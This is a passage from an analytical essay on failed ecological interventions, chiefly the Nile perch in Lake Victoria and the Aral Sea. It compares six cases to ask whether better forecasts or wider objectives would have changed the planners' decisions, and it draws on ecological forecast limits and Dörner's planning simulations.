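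The officials expected the perch to reduce the number of haplochromines. In 1955 Kinloch said that the perch would probably affect fish "of little or no commercial value", and the plan was for it to eat those fish. He probably did not expect extinctions. Two years earlier, the Colonial Office's fisheries adviser had written that people could exterminate game animals but, with a few exceptions, not fish. The officials therefore foresaw a decline in haplochromines but not the loss of whole species, and preserving species was not part of their objective.

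### An accurate forecast would have helped the officials' case

An accurate forecast in 1955 would have shown Kinloch and Rhodes five times the catch, a new export industry and the end of a great many fish they regarded as worthless. It would have refuted Fryer's main argument, and the department could have stocked the lake openly. Rhodes might have hesitated over the families who could no longer afford fish, but the jobs and higher incomes would probably have persuaded him. The case therefore fails the better-knowledge test more clearly than any of the earlier ones.

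A trial would not have stopped the introduction either, because officials who wanted more fish would have considered it a success. Scientists at Jinja wanted to wait for the results from Lake Kyoga. Native tilapia had fallen below 5% of the catch there by 1968, but the total catch rose from about 4,500 tons in 1956 to about 160,000 in 1977, four-fifths of it perch and Nile tilapia.

Someone who cared about the haplochromines would have judged the introduction quite differently. Given what was believed in 1955, they would have known that the perch was meant to eat these fish in huge numbers and that scientists considered the effects unpredictable, though they would not have predicted mass extinction. Waiting for results from Lake Kyoga would have meant losing a few years of fishing, so even a modest concern for the haplochromines would have justified the delay. To that extent, the wider-objective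 test is positive.

If the perch brought $280 million in benefits by 1989 and wiped out 200 to 250 species, refusing it permanently would have been justified only if each species was worth at least $1.1 to $1.4 million. This is a lower limit because the benefits continued after 1989 and the perch did not cause every extinction.

Ogutu-Ohwayo reports that before the perch took over, all the East African governments were planning to invest in trawling for haplochromines. In Lake Malawi, a fifth of the cichlid species disappeared from the catch after three years of trawling. Pursuing the same objective, more fish to eat and sell, could therefore have destroyed many of Lake Victoria's species even without the perch. Researchers have since derived a similar pattern mathematically for objectives that omit some of what people value.

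The response to the harm is weaker evidence here than in China, because nobody could have removed the perch from a lake of 70,000 square kilometers, and by then the three countries were independent and had different officials. Still, the priorities look much the same. Ogutu-Ohwayo's earlier study recommended catching more of the largest perch in Lake Kyoga to protect the Nile tilapia, another introduced fish that sold well. The demand to save the haplochromines came from biologists. At a 1985 congress in Stockholm, they called for captive breeding stocks, frozen "gene banks" and intensive fishing of the perch, according to *The Nile Perch Question*, a review for the United Nations' food agency, FAO.

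### Would knowing what the cichlids were have changed what people valued?

The better-knowledge test keeps the objective fixed, but people sometimes come to value a thing because they learn what it is. The haplochromines are a plausible example. They are a species flock, a large group of species that evolved from a common ancestor in one place, in this case very fast. The lake was one of the best places in the world to study how new species form.

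Pringle dates the discovery to the mid-1970s, but part of it came earlier. In 1958 Humphrey Greenwood, who divided his time between the British Museum and the Jinja laboratory, gave a paper to the International Congress of Zoology. *Evolution and Speciation in the Haplochromis (Pisces, Cichlidae) of Lake Victoria* called the fish a species flock and described how they had specialized in different foods. At the time, Greenwood knew of about seventy *Haplochromis* species that lived only in the lake, a small fraction of the later count.

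A colleague at the laboratory that was fighting the perch knew that the "trash fish" were remarkable, but Pringle found that nobody argued in the policy discussions for keeping them for their own sake. Biologists had barely begun to value the diversity of species in itself. Administrators were already threatening to close the laboratory for doing research of no practical use, and an appeal to evolutionary theory would probably have confirmed their suspicions.

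Whether more knowledge would have changed the officials' minds depends on how broadly they valued wildlife. Colonial governments protected some animals, and the fisheries adviser who thought fish impossible to exterminate argued that game needed sanctuaries because it was in danger of extermination. Someone who already cared about losing rare animals was missing only facts about fish, and could have extended that concern to the haplochromines on learning that they were unique and easy to wipe out. Those facts would have mattered little to someone who valued fish only as food or sport.

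An official who wanted only a larger catch would have had no reason to study the haplochromines, either. The dust survey in the river example was merely useless to the planner, but a study that might change a planner's values is worse than useless by the planner's present values. By 1989 the perch was adding about $63 million a year to the value of the catch. If studying the haplochromines had a one in ten chance of turning the official against the perch, the official should have counted the study as an expected loss of $6.3 million a year. Few people reason so coldly, and many would want to know if they were about to destroy something they would come to value, but that wish is itself a wider objective than the size of the catch.

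A later decision suggests that knowledge matters but does not settle the question. In the 1980s officials in Queensland, which had released the cane toad half a century earlier, considered stocking Nile perch. They studied what had happened in Lakes Victoria and Kyoga, concluded that the fish could be disastrous for Australia's native aquatic animals, and dropped the idea. They had the facts that Kinloch lacked, but they also had a broader objective. If they had wanted only fish, they would not have treated a fivefold increase in the catch as a warning.

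Ogutu-Ohwayo, a Ugandan fisheries scientist, weighed the same facts differently in 1989, by which time everyone in the dispute knew what a species flock was. He accepted that the haplochromines were of great scientific interest and that the perch had helped to destroy them. He advised against introducing large predators except where conserving the resident fish was not a priority. But he pointed out that people in rich countries, who had plenty of other protein, tended to put the species first, while the governments around the lake had to feed their people.

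## The Aral Sea: a loss that planners foresaw and accepted, and harms they got wrong

The officials who stocked Lake Victoria with Nile perch expected the fish to reduce the cichlids, but not to wipe out whole species. Soviet planners foresaw a larger loss when they predicted that irrigating more of Central Asia would dry up much of the Aral Sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake. Some experts thought this was a good trade. But the planners were badly wrong about what the exposed seabed would do to nearby people and crops.

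### A lake with no outlet

The Aral Sea lies in the desert between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Most of its water comes from two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, which rise in mountains to the southeast. Water leaves only by evaporation, so the lake's volume changes each year by

ΔV = R + P − E

where *R* is the inflow from rivers, *P* is the rain and snow that fall on the lake, and *E* is evaporation. (Groundwater adds another three or four cubic kilometers.) The geographer Philip Micklin, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), gives these yearly averages, here rounded to the nearest cubic kilometer:

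| | River inflow | Rain and snow | Evaporation | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–60 | 55 | 8 | 64 | −1 |
| 1960–70 | 43 | 8 | 63 | −12 |
| 1970–85 | 16 | 7 | 56 | −33 |

A lake like this eventually stops shrinking, because a smaller surface loses less water. By Micklin's figures, about 0.9 meters more water evaporates from the Aral each year than falls on it, so each cubic kilometer of annual inflow can maintain about 1,100 square kilometers of lake. Between 1981 and 1985 the rivers delivered only 5.2 cubic kilometers a year, enough to maintain a lake of about 6,000 square kilometers, which is less than a tenth of the Aral's area in 1960.

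People had irrigated the region for thousands of years without draining the lake in this way. In 1960 irrigation covered 5 million hectares and used up about 40 cubic kilometers of water a year, yet the lake's level had varied by less than a meter since 1910. Much of the irrigation water would never have reached the lake, because the rivers used to lose it when they flooded their deltas each spring. By the 1960s irrigation had reduced those natural losses about as far as it could, so any further growth in irrigation reduced the flow into the lake. The Karakum Canal, which carries water from the Amu Darya into the desert, took 225 cubic kilometers between 1956 and 1986. Dry years in the 1970s reduced the inflow further, but Tarr and Trushin's *Did the Desire for Cotton Self-Sufficiency Lead to the Aral Sea Environmental Disaster?* attributes only about a tenth of the lost inflow to climate.

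Micklin records what happened to the lake:

| | 1960 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface level above the sea | 53.4 m | 40.5 m |
| Area | 68,000 km² | 41,000 km² |
| Volume | 1,090 km³ | 374 km³ |
| Salt per liter | 10 g | 27 g |

By 2025 only about 5,100 square kilometers of the lake remained, according to *Fading of a Sea* (2026), a National Geographic map. Euronews (2026) reports that the eastern part dried out in 2014 and the western part is almost gone. Only the North Aral, which Kazakhstan has closed off with a dam, is recovering. Trend's *Kazakhstan boosts water inflow to North Aral Sea* (2026) reports that its volume rose from 18.9 cubic kilometers in 2022 to 23.4 in August 2026, still only 2% of what the whole lake held in 1960.

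### What a cubic meter of water was worth

Some Russians considered the Aral a waste of water long before anyone drained it. In 1908 the geographer Alexander Voeikov called it a blunder of nature, according to United Nations University's *Societal recognition of the Aral Sea problem*. Siegelbaum's essay, also called *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, recounts that in 1939 the head of Uzbekistan's Communist Party, Usman Iusupov, complained that the Amu Darya emptied into the lake "without benefit" while farmland went short of water.

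In the 1950s and 1960s, planners preparing a large expansion of irrigation predicted that it would shrink the Aral Sea substantially. In 1968 the party newspaper *Pravda* told its readers that by the end of the century "essentially, the Aral Sea will no longer exist" (Wise, 2026, *Can the Aral Sea be reborn?*). Experts defended the plan by arguing that a cubic meter of river water would produce far more value on a field than in the lake.

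Soviet figures in United Nations University's *Increases in morbidity* allow a rough version of their comparison. In 1973, researchers at the Academy of Sciences projected that changes in the lake would cost the economy 15 to 30 million rubles a year. Dividing that loss by the 55 cubic kilometers of water that used to flow in each year gives a value to the lake's users of at most 0.05 kopecks (hundredths of a ruble) per cubic meter. In one district on the Syr Darya, a hectare of irrigated land produced 536 rubles' worth of crops in 1966. If it used 12,300 cubic meters of water, the basin's average in 1980, each cubic meter brought in 4.4 kopecks, about 80 times as much.

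Planners counted the benefits of irrigation more generously than those of the lake. They used the total value of crops without subtracting the 380 rubles the government was spending on each hectare in that district. Subtracting it leaves about 1.3 kopecks per cubic meter, which is still more than 20 times the value of water in the lake, so a more careful account of farming costs would not have saved the lake.

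The more serious omissions were in the estimate of damage. Wheeler (2016), in a thesis on the region's fishing communities, quotes a Soviet scientific council's 1971 resolution on the Aral. The resolution listed expected damage to shipping, fish stocks, muskrat breeding and livestock, and concluded that the benefits of irrigation were far greater. It also mentioned effects on the surrounding land that economists could not measure directly, but gave them no value. Its analysis left out the rising salinity, which harmed fish even more than the loss of water did. Because it compared farm output with the lake's economic products, it also left out drinking water, human health and the survival of species that nobody sold.

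Planners also overlooked a third use for their money, reducing water waste. In the early 1980s, only about 60% of the water withdrawn by irrigation systems was used productively in the fields, the lowest share of any Soviet region. Wheeler argues that repairing old canals would have made more economic sense than building new ones.

Finally, the comparison treated every cubic meter of water as equally valuable. If water is always worth more on a field than in the lake, the best plan is to give the lake nothing, and some experts did regard its reduction to a small pool of brine as "both desirable and inevitable". But irrigation expanded onto poorer soils, so each new cubic meter produced less. The United Nations University study estimates that abandoning the worst 5% of irrigated land would save 7 cubic kilometers of water a year. That would maintain nearly 8,000 square kilometers of lake,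 more than is left today.

### The salt crust that never formed

The Aral contained about 10 billion tons of salt in 1960, and planners had to consider what would happen to it as the lake dried up. According to Micklin, optimistic scientists expected the lake to deposit calcium carbonate and calcium sulfate first. The wind could carry these away, but they do little harm to plants. More toxic salts would follow as the water became saltier, but the scientists thought sodium chloride (common salt) would by then form a hard crust and hold everything in place. Some suggested farming the dry seabed. Others said the lake hardly affected the climate beyond its shores, so losing it would not matter there.

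They were wrong about the order in which the salts would appear and about the crust. Toxic salts appeared alongside the milder ones, partly because salty groundwater rose through the exposed seabed and evaporated. The surface stayed loose, with no sign of a protective crust by 1988. This would have been difficult to predict from theory. Nield and colleagues (2016) wrote that researchers still knew little about how short-term changes in temperature and humidity affect the erosion of such crusts.

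A few scientists warned of serious damage, and the planners ignored them. Edelstein (2012) argues in *Disaster by Design* that people understood in advance that the region would turn to desert and its soils would become salty. Micklin's account suggests that only a minority foresaw this, and that even they underestimated the harm.

Satellites first detected major salt storms in 1975. By the 1980s, wind was carrying an estimated 43 million metric tons of salt a year off the seabed and dropping it over 150,000 to 200,000 square kilometers. That averages two to three tons per hectare, though much of the salt was calcium sulfate, which is less harmful. Most of the storms that scientists tracked passed over the farms and wetlands of the Amu Darya delta. The tonnage estimate is rough. *When the Aral Sea dried up, Central Asia became dustier* (Sidik, 2022) reports that clouds hide more than two-thirds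 of the region's dust storms from satellites.

The climate changed too. About 100 km south of the lake, May was on average at least 3°C warmer in 1960–81 than in the previous 25 years, and October was around 1°C colder. In the northern delta, the growing season shortened by ten days, which forced some cotton farms to switch to rice, a crop that needs even more water.

The fishery ended much as planners had expected. The catch fell from 48,000 tons in 1957 to nothing by the early 1980s, and by then 20 of the lake's 24 native fish species had disappeared. About 60,000 people had depended on the fishery for work.

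Health also deteriorated, but it is hard to know how much of this the shrinking lake caused. Infant mortality in Uzbekistan rose from 31 deaths per 1,000 births in 1970 to 46 in 1986, while in Russia it fell. A doctor in Nukus, the main city of the delta, told the journalist William Ellis that one clinic had treated 74 cases of throat cancer in 1959 and 366 in the latest year (*A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*, 1990). The local population had grown two and a half times, so the rate had roughly doubled. Dust and salty drinking water probably contributed. But cotton farmers also used enormous quantities of pesticide and most towns had no sewers, which would have made people ill even if the lake had not shrunk.

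### New fields after the storms began

In 1975 a Soviet commission on the Aral recorded two opposing views. Some experts said the falling water level was unavoidable and would do no serious harm. Others wanted to stabilize the lake at the highest possible level. The irrigated area kept growing, from 5 million hectares in 1960 to nearly 6.5 million in 1980 and about 7.6 million in 1987.

The government also restricted the debate, allowing articles on the subject only in classified publications. In 1983 the Academy's Institute of Geography and other bodies sent the party leadership a full report on the damage. Only the minister for water management, N. F. Vasilyev, replied. He rejected the report and enclosed a statement by agricultural scientists in favor of more irrigation. A government resolution in 1988 finally acknowledged the disaster and promised the deltas some water, but it also authorized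 more irrigated land.

Officials introduced limits in 1982 to reduce waste, which helped cut irrigation withdrawals from 120 cubic kilometers in 1980 to 104 in 1987, even though the irrigated area grew by 17%. This did little for the lake, because less of the water drained back into the rivers. Uzbekistan has likewise cut its irrigation water use by 8 cubic kilometers since 2021, but Wise reports that growing production has more than offset the savings, and none of that water has gone back to nature.

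### The loss that planners expected

The shrinking of the lake was an unweighted effect, or nearly so. It fails the better-knowledge test because planners had predicted it correctly and went ahead. The case is clearer here than the Nile perch case.

Some planners may have hoped to replace part of the water, but they let the lake shrink for a quarter of a century without doing so. Tarr and Trushin say that Soviet scholars in the 1960s studied a canal meant to save the lake by bringing 27 cubic kilometers of water a year from the Siberian river Ob. The government abandoned the idea in 1986, after opposition in Russia. If planners had been counting on this canal, their mistake was partly a bad political forecast. But Micklin describes the canal's main purpose as providing more water for irrigation. Even if all 27 cubic kilometers had gone to the lake, they would have maintained only about 30,000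 square kilometers, less than half its original size.

The wider-objective test gives a positive but limited result. Water in the lake would have had to be valued at more than 20 times its projected economic value to outweigh the profit from a typical field. That is a large weight, but someone who cared about an entire sea and the towns around it, or who penalized irreversible change, might well have chosen it. A much smaller weight would have been enough to protect part of the lake by forgoing the least productive irrigation.

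The government did give the lake some consideration. In 1965 it ordered a plan for the whole basin that would take fishing into account, but the plan was delayed and water withdrawals kept rising. Later it brought frozen ocean fish to the canneries, at great expense, to preserve jobs. Officials evidently cared about employment in the fishing towns, but not enough to give up irrigation.

Planners had foreseen that the lake would shrink, so one would expect them to carry on when it did. Their response therefore adds little to this verdict.

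### The harms they did not expect

The planners, at least those who believed in the crust, did not foresee the salt storms or the change in climate. But even an accurate forecast probably would not have stopped the project on economic grounds.

A 1983 study estimated the yearly damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles, of which agriculture accounted for 42%. That is about 0.2 kopecks for each cubic meter of water that no longer reached the lake. A 1986 magazine article estimated 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year for the whole region, or 3 to 4 kopecks per cubic meter, without explaining the calculation. By then the district on the Syr Darya was earning about 1.9 kopecks per cubic meter after costs, so irrigation was clearly profitable on the first estimate and made a loss on the second.

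The first estimate is too low, because it covers only one part of the region and attributes just 6% of the damage to living and working conditions. The second may be too high. The United Nations University study's preferred measure is the cost of repairing the damage, at least 37 billion rubles, but rebuilding inefficient irrigation systems makes up most of the cost in such estimates. Farmers would have needed much of that work even if the lake had stayed full.

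Planners also overestimated what irrigation would achieve. Sokolov (1987), in *Fate of the Aral Sea*, quotes a Soviet design institute's 1962 promise that the irrigated area would double and use 70 cubic kilometers of water a year. Twenty-five years later, the area had grown by only half and was using 90 cubic kilometers a year. Each hectare needed about 12,000 cubic meters instead of the 7,000 the institute had assumed. Tarr and Trushin conclude that if the Soviet Union had counted the full cost of water, it should have imported more of its cotton. But the government wanted to be self-sufficient in cotton and to earn foreign currency from it, and was willing to accept that cost. With an accurate forecast, it would probably have built a smaller project rather than none.

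Concern for people's health would not have been enough by itself either, if planners were sure that a crust would form. In that respect they resemble the planner in the river example, who needed both corrections. But they had heard warnings, which might have been enough for someone who cared about illness. They could also have checked whether a crust was forming before they built more canals, because nearly 8,000 square kilometers of seabed were already exposed by 1971. Unlike in the cases of the shrimp and the toads, decision-makers had years to observe the early results while they could still limit the damage.

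How officials responded once the harm was discovered is strong evidence here, because halting the expansion of irrigation was easier than undoing it. Officials had good reasons to keep existing canals running. Irrigated land produced over 90% of the region's harvest, and a deputy water minister asked William Ellis what people would do for work, and what they would eat, if the government cut irrigation by half. Those reasons do not explain why officials kept adding fields for more than a decade after the first big storms. They wanted work and food for a fast-growing population, but the new fields were not increasing the cotton harvest. Kenneth Frederick, an economist writing in the magazine *Resources* in 1991, reports that Central Asia grew 7% less cotton in 1987 than its 1976–80 average, on 15% more land. Salt building up in badly drained soil was an important reason for the decline.

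### Why the water ministry had little reason to look

According to the United Nations University study, the irrigation ministry's budget depended on the scale of its construction work, not on the harvest. A government that wanted only cotton should have stopped expanding irrigation when that no longer produced more cotton, and should have wanted to know whether salt would blow onto its fields. Farms also had little interest in cotton varieties that needed less water, because they received money according to how much irrigation and spraying they planned. Wheeler likewise blames the interests of particular departments and regional leaders rather than a single plan by "the state".

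Such a ministry had nothing to gain from a study of the seabed. A reassuring result would not have changed its plans, and an alarming one might have stopped it from building a canal. The state as a whole would have benefited from the study, but it relied on the ministry for its plans and prevented outsiders from publishing their objections. A narrow objective in one department could therefore keep the whole government from learning something that mattered to its own goals.

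This explains why the ministry did not investigate, but not why scientists believed in the crust. Micklin traces that theory to a 1969 book from the Institute of Geography, whose researchers did not depend on canal building for their budget. They seem to have made an honest mistake. In 1983, when dust was blowing, the same institute helped write the report that the minister rejected.

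## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

At the Aral Sea, planners foresaw one great loss and accepted it, and some of them were honestly mistaken about another. Most of the other cases lean more clearly towards one explanation:

| | Goal | Was it met? | What was lost | What people knew beforehand | Would an accurate model have changed the decision? | Would a wider objective? | Response to discovery |
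|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opossum shrimp | More and bigger kokanee | No, the fishery collapsed | Kokanee, and the eagle gathering that depended on them | Shrimp go deep by day; no reports yet of harm to kokanee | Yes | No | Managers tried to restock kokanee |
| Sparrows | More grain | No, harvests fell | Grain, and perhaps two million lives | Sparrows also eat insects; biologists disagreed about the balance | Yes | Hardly | Mao ended the killing within about a year |
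| Cane toads | Fewer beetles, more sugar | No sign of it | Snakes, goannas, quolls and other predators | Toads might rarely meet the main beetle; toads are poisonous | Yes, but only because the toads failed | Perhaps, by delaying the release | Officials went on praising the toads |
| Thistle weevil | Less musk thistle | Yes | Native thistles | The weevil accepts native thistles | Probably not | Yes, at least by requiring more tests | Nobody measured the damage until the 1990s |
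| Nile perch | A bigger catch | Yes, fivefold | Perhaps half of 500 cichlid species | The perch would eat cichlids in huge numbers | No | Yes, at least by delaying the release | Biologists, not fishery managers, tried to save the cichlids |
| Aral Sea | More irrigated crops | Partly | Most of the lake and all of its fishery | The lake would shrink; a few scientists warned of worse | Only by making the project smaller | Yes, for part of the lake | Officials kept adding fields |

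An accurate model would have stopped the three projects that failed at their own goal, but probably none of the three that wholly or partly achieved it. This pattern follows almost directly from the better-knowledge test, so it isn't a finding about ecosystems. If planners care about a single outcome, an accurate forecast changes their decision only when another option would have produced more of that outcome. They would have dropped a project that beat doing nothing only if someone had shown them a better way to get the same result, as repairing old canals might have been for Soviet irrigation.

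Montana's managers and China's leaders would both have acted differently with an accurate model, so the test groups them together. What people knew beforehand is more informative because it separates the two cases. More research might have been enough to save the kokanee in Montana, but in China, leaders would also have had to listen to the research.

In the toad and weevil cases, the goal determined which questions people investigated, so they learned much more about poultry and crops than about native species. At Lake Victoria and the Aral Sea, officials expected a loss and went ahead, though Lake Victoria's was much larger than they expected.

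So only the shrimp case fits the usual idea of an unintended consequence, in which well-meaning people could not easily have known better. Even that excuse is weaker for the lake stocked in 1975. In the other five cases, people already had the facts that mattered most to the decision or could have got them fairly easily.

### What records and trials could have shown

How much more would a more capable planner have known? That depends on where the missing information was. Some of it was already on record, some would have taken an experiment, and some was probably out of reach:

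| | Already on record | What a trial or early monitoring could have shown | Probably beyond any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opossum shrimp | Shrimp and kokanee live at different depths (by 1971) | Whether kokanee benefited, after several years in a similar lake | How fast lake trout would multiply |
| Sparrows | Sparrows eat both grain and insects | Harvests with and without sparrows | The national loss in tons |
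| Cane toads | The greyback beetle spends little time on the ground; Australia has no native toads | Whether toads caught the beetle, and whether snakes and goannas survived eating toads | Which predators would recover decades later |
| Thistle weevil | The weevil accepts native thistles | How many eggs it lays when it has no musk thistle | How far each native species would decline |
| Nile perch | The perch eats cichlids | Native fish collapsing while the total catch grew | How many species would disappear, and when |
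| Aral Sea | How much water the lake needs | That no salt crust was forming | How much the dust would harm people's health |

A planner who was better at reasoning could have used the existing records well. In 1935, for example, existing data were enough to suspect that toad poison might kill Australian snakes. Better reasoning is less able to replace a trial, because testing the toads would still have meant keeping them in a pen for a whole beetle season. A more capable planner would have thought of the trial sooner and designed it better, but only if the planner wanted the answer. An official who cared only about the size of the catch would have read the results from Lake Kyoga correctly and stocked Lake Victoria with more confidence.

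### How far ahead ecologists can predict

How much of an ecosystem's future can't be predicted depends partly on the ecosystem itself. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, define the forecast horizon as the point at which predictions stop being good enough to use. They distinguish a system's intrinsic predictability, which is how well the best possible model could predict it, from its realized predictability, which is how well an existing model does. A more capable forecaster can bring realized predictability closer to the intrinsic limit but can't exceed that limit.

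In a chaotic system that limit is severe, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow, the forecast horizon is roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every ten days, a 1% error in the initial count of some species grows to 32% after 50 days. If an error of 32% makes the forecast useless, a count ten times as accurate would extend the forecast only to about 83 days. In one experiment that Petchey and colleagues describe, researchers kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory for about eight years and sampled them 690 times, but the plankton were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead.

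None of the six decisions required that sort of forecast, though. Managers at Flathead Lake needed to know whether shrimp would increase or reduce the number of kokanee, not how many water fleas there would be on a particular day in 1987.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. The ecologist Peter Yodzis studied lasting changes to food webs, such as the addition of a fish, in work discussed by Petchey and colleagues. He counted the direction of an effect as predictable if it was the same in at least 95% of cases. Many effects did not meet this standard because it was uncertain how strongly each species affected the others. China's biologists faced the same problem when they disagreed about whether sparrows did more good than harm.

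Later studies are more encouraging. Ecologists can sometimes measure interactions between species accurately enough to predict the direction of an effect, although complex food webs demand greater accuracy. Totals may also be easier to forecast than the abundance of single species. When Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing, evolving species, they could predict its total biomass further ahead than the abundance of one species. If that holds more widely, better forecasting will often help managers achieve the total they want, such as a larger catch, before it helps people concerned about a particular species of fish.

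All these calculations assume that the forecaster's model includes the right processes. Doak, Estes and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics*, define an ecological surprise as a large, unanticipated change in a species' abundance caused by a process nobody had suspected. Most of the established field ecologists they surveyed had seen at least one. One surprise in a career is not many, and the survey doesn't establish how often an ordinary prediction fails. But Doak and colleagues sensibly conclude that better statistics will not remove this kind of uncertainty and that managers should act cautiously and adjust as they learn.

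Newer work has slightly extended the limits of ecological forecasting. Bray and Wang (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, found regular patterns in how the abundance of plankton, shoreline mollusks and forest species varies, and used them to predict swings larger than any in the historical data. Their method uses long, frequent records, which hardly existed at the sites of the six failures. Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues, in *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, compared communities under constant and declining light. They found that greater diversity does not necessarily make an ecosystem harder to forecast, and may help when conditions change. They therefore caution against assuming that an ecosystem with few species will be easy to predict.

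Given the limits on prediction, getting the size of the harm wrong is excusable. Skipping a trial is harder to excuse, because a trial is most useful when nobody can work out the direction of the effect in advance. These limits hardly apply to the shrinking of the Aral Sea, which planners predicted decades ahead.

### Planners with broad aims and plenty of data

Besides missing knowledge and a narrow objective, a third explanation may be that people overlook something they do care about and could easily have found out. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this by putting ordinary people in charge of simulated places. His lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting amid Uncertainty and Complexity") (1983) explains that politicians are hard to study directly because they dislike being watched at work and biographies of them are often incomplete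 or false.

One of the simulated places was Tanaland, an invented region of Africa. The players' task was to promote the well-being of the inhabitants and the surrounding region, and they could do almost anything they liked. According to *Sim City* (2022), a post on the blog Leadership Reverie, they could fertilize fields, build dams and irrigation systems, and improve medical care. At six planning sessions over ten simulated years, they could review the results and cancel or change earlier decisions.

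The first three sessions usually went well, according to the software blog Terse Systems' summary of Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*. There was more food, fewer people died and more children were born. Then famine broke out, typically in the 88th month. The population dropped below its original level, the herds died and the land became barren. One player, however, finished with a stable population and a much better quality of life.

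Dörner's explanation is that the food supply grew by a steady amount while the population grew by a steady percentage. Suppose that 800 people live on land that can feed 1,000, that improvements feed another 60 people each year, and that the population grows by 6% a year. The surplus rises from 200 people's food to 230 over the first four years, which looks like progress. By the tenth year it is down to 167, and in the fifteenth year there is too little food. A player who checked only whether people had enough to eat would find nothing wrong until then.

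The players could have foreseen this. Information about groundwater, soil and population growth was available on request, but most players did not ask for it. Players who did badly also seldom asked why something had happened. Successful players made many small decisions and checked whether each had worked as expected.

Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, describe a similar lapse in a later simulation, in which players help about 500 semi-nomadic herders in the Sahel. One team considered extending the pasture but dropped the idea after finding enough grass for the present herd, without asking how many cattle there would be in a few years. In a third simulation, of a chocolate company, a team that had boosted sales used the same measures when sales of one product fell again, although the problem this time was a shortage of sales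 representatives. The people who copied the interventions at Kootenay Lake and in Puerto Rico seem to have made much the same error.

In the decision rule, leaving out an outcome because the planner never thought of it has the same effect as giving it no weight. But the remedy is different, since it may be enough for someone to mention the outcome. *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), published on the website Scattered Thoughts, distinguishes between explicit and implicit goals. A planner may set out to stop insects from eating crops and forget the implicit goal of keeping the local ecosystem intact, because the ecosystem is fine at the moment. This is close to what Merton called the immediacy of interest.

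But general advice was not enough to prevent such lapses. Dörner's team taught some players how to deal with complex systems. These players felt the lesson had helped and could discuss their failures in better terms, but they performed no better than the others. Repeated practice did help. In another comparison, 15 senior managers did significantly better than 15 students, though the team could not say whether talent or experience was the reason. In the 1983 lecture, Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor educational background explained who did well.

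These experiments can't show how often real planners fail through inattention. Dörner's team deliberately made Tanaland so difficult that most players would fail. The Scattered Thoughts notes point out that the experimenters seem to have had a lot of freedom to influence which behavior succeeded, and recommend treating these studies as exploratory. Dörner also compared extremely good players with extremely bad ones to make the differences vivid, which leaves out most people. The experiments do show that a broad goal and free access to data are not always enough to prevent a disaster.

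Inattention explains some of the six failures better than others. It fits the toads, because nobody seems to have connected two well-known facts about poison and native predators. It may also fit the shrimp, since the danger from lake trout was fairly easy to foresee. It doesn't fit the sparrows, the perch or the Aral Sea, where critics warned of the danger before the worst of the damage.

Dörner's results also make it harder to interpret how people respond when they discover the harm. Some players who had set out to improve people's lives reacted to a famine by saying that the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others threatened factory workers with execution when production fell. Failing players were significantly more likely to become aggressive or to avoid the problem. A callous response can therefore be a way of coping with failure, and does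 not prove that the person never cared. The Soviet minister who rejected the 1983 report on the Aral may have been defending past decisions as well as future canals.

### Removing cordgrass slowly to protect a bird

When land managers in San Francisco Bay faced a decision, the potential loss was known and somebody included it in the calculation. In the mid-1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers planted an Atlantic cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, to reclaim marshland. It crossed with the native cordgrass, and the hybrid invaded about 800 acres. Managers began eradicating it in 2005. By then the endangered California clapper rail, which lives only in the bay, had come to depend on the hybrid for nesting, because development and the invasion had destroyed much of the bird's native habitat.

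*When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery*, from UC Davis, describes a model of this conflict that Adam Lampert and colleagues at the university published in *Science* in 2014. They combined biological and economic data to find the best way to spend a limited budget on removing the hybrid and restoring native cordgrass. If managers considered either task alone, they should do it as fast as possible. Once the researchers included the rail, the best plan was to remove the hybrid less intensively over a longer period, to give native plants time to replace it.

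A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the hybrid covers 100 hectares, the rails need 60 hectares of cordgrass of either kind, and native cordgrass can spread over 10 hectares of cleared ground a year. If managers clear everything in the first year, the rails have nowhere to nest, and enough native grass takes six years to grow. If managers instead clear 40 hectares in the first year and then 10 a year as the native grass spreads, the rails always have 60 hectares. Eradication then takes seven years instead of one, and managers have to keep the remaining hybrid from spreading.

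The wider objective changed the schedule for eradication but not the goal. This was possible because people can remove grass a little at a time. Soviet planners could likewise have protected part of the Aral Sea by irrigating less land. But officials couldn't put a few Nile perch into Lake Victoria and expect the population to stay small, so a modest concern for cichlids could have justified only delaying the introduction or refusing it.

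The model also depended on good ecological information. Giving weight to the rail would have achieved little if nobody had known that it nested in the hybrid or how slowly native cordgrass recovers. The result is a recommendation rather than a record of what managers did, and they had already removed about 92% of the hybrid by the time the study appeared.

### A sample of famous failures

People remember these six interventions because they went badly, and perhaps because several make a good story about experts who ignored a warning. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often interventions fail. Fewer than 1% of the agents released against weeds, for example, are known to have seriously harmed other plants. Three of the six projects met their goal and three didn't, but we can't infer from this how common each kind of failure is.

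Choosing cases because they failed can also distort the explanation of why they failed. Dörner and Güss use the term "outcome sampling" for starting with a disaster and looking for the errors that led to it, and they used simulations partly to avoid it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, ten do serious harm, and critics object to eight of those ten and to 200 of the other 990. A historian who studies only the ten disasters finds that critics had warned about 80% of them, and concludes that officials should have listened. But an official who heard an objection to a release at the time would have faced only about a 4% chance of serious harm, because 200 of the 208 objections were false alarms.

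On those numbers, a release that critics opposed was still about 15 times as likely to do serious harm as one they had not opposed. Canceling all 208 would sacrifice large benefits if most would have been useful, but testing them all might well be worthwhile, especially when nobody can undo a mistake.

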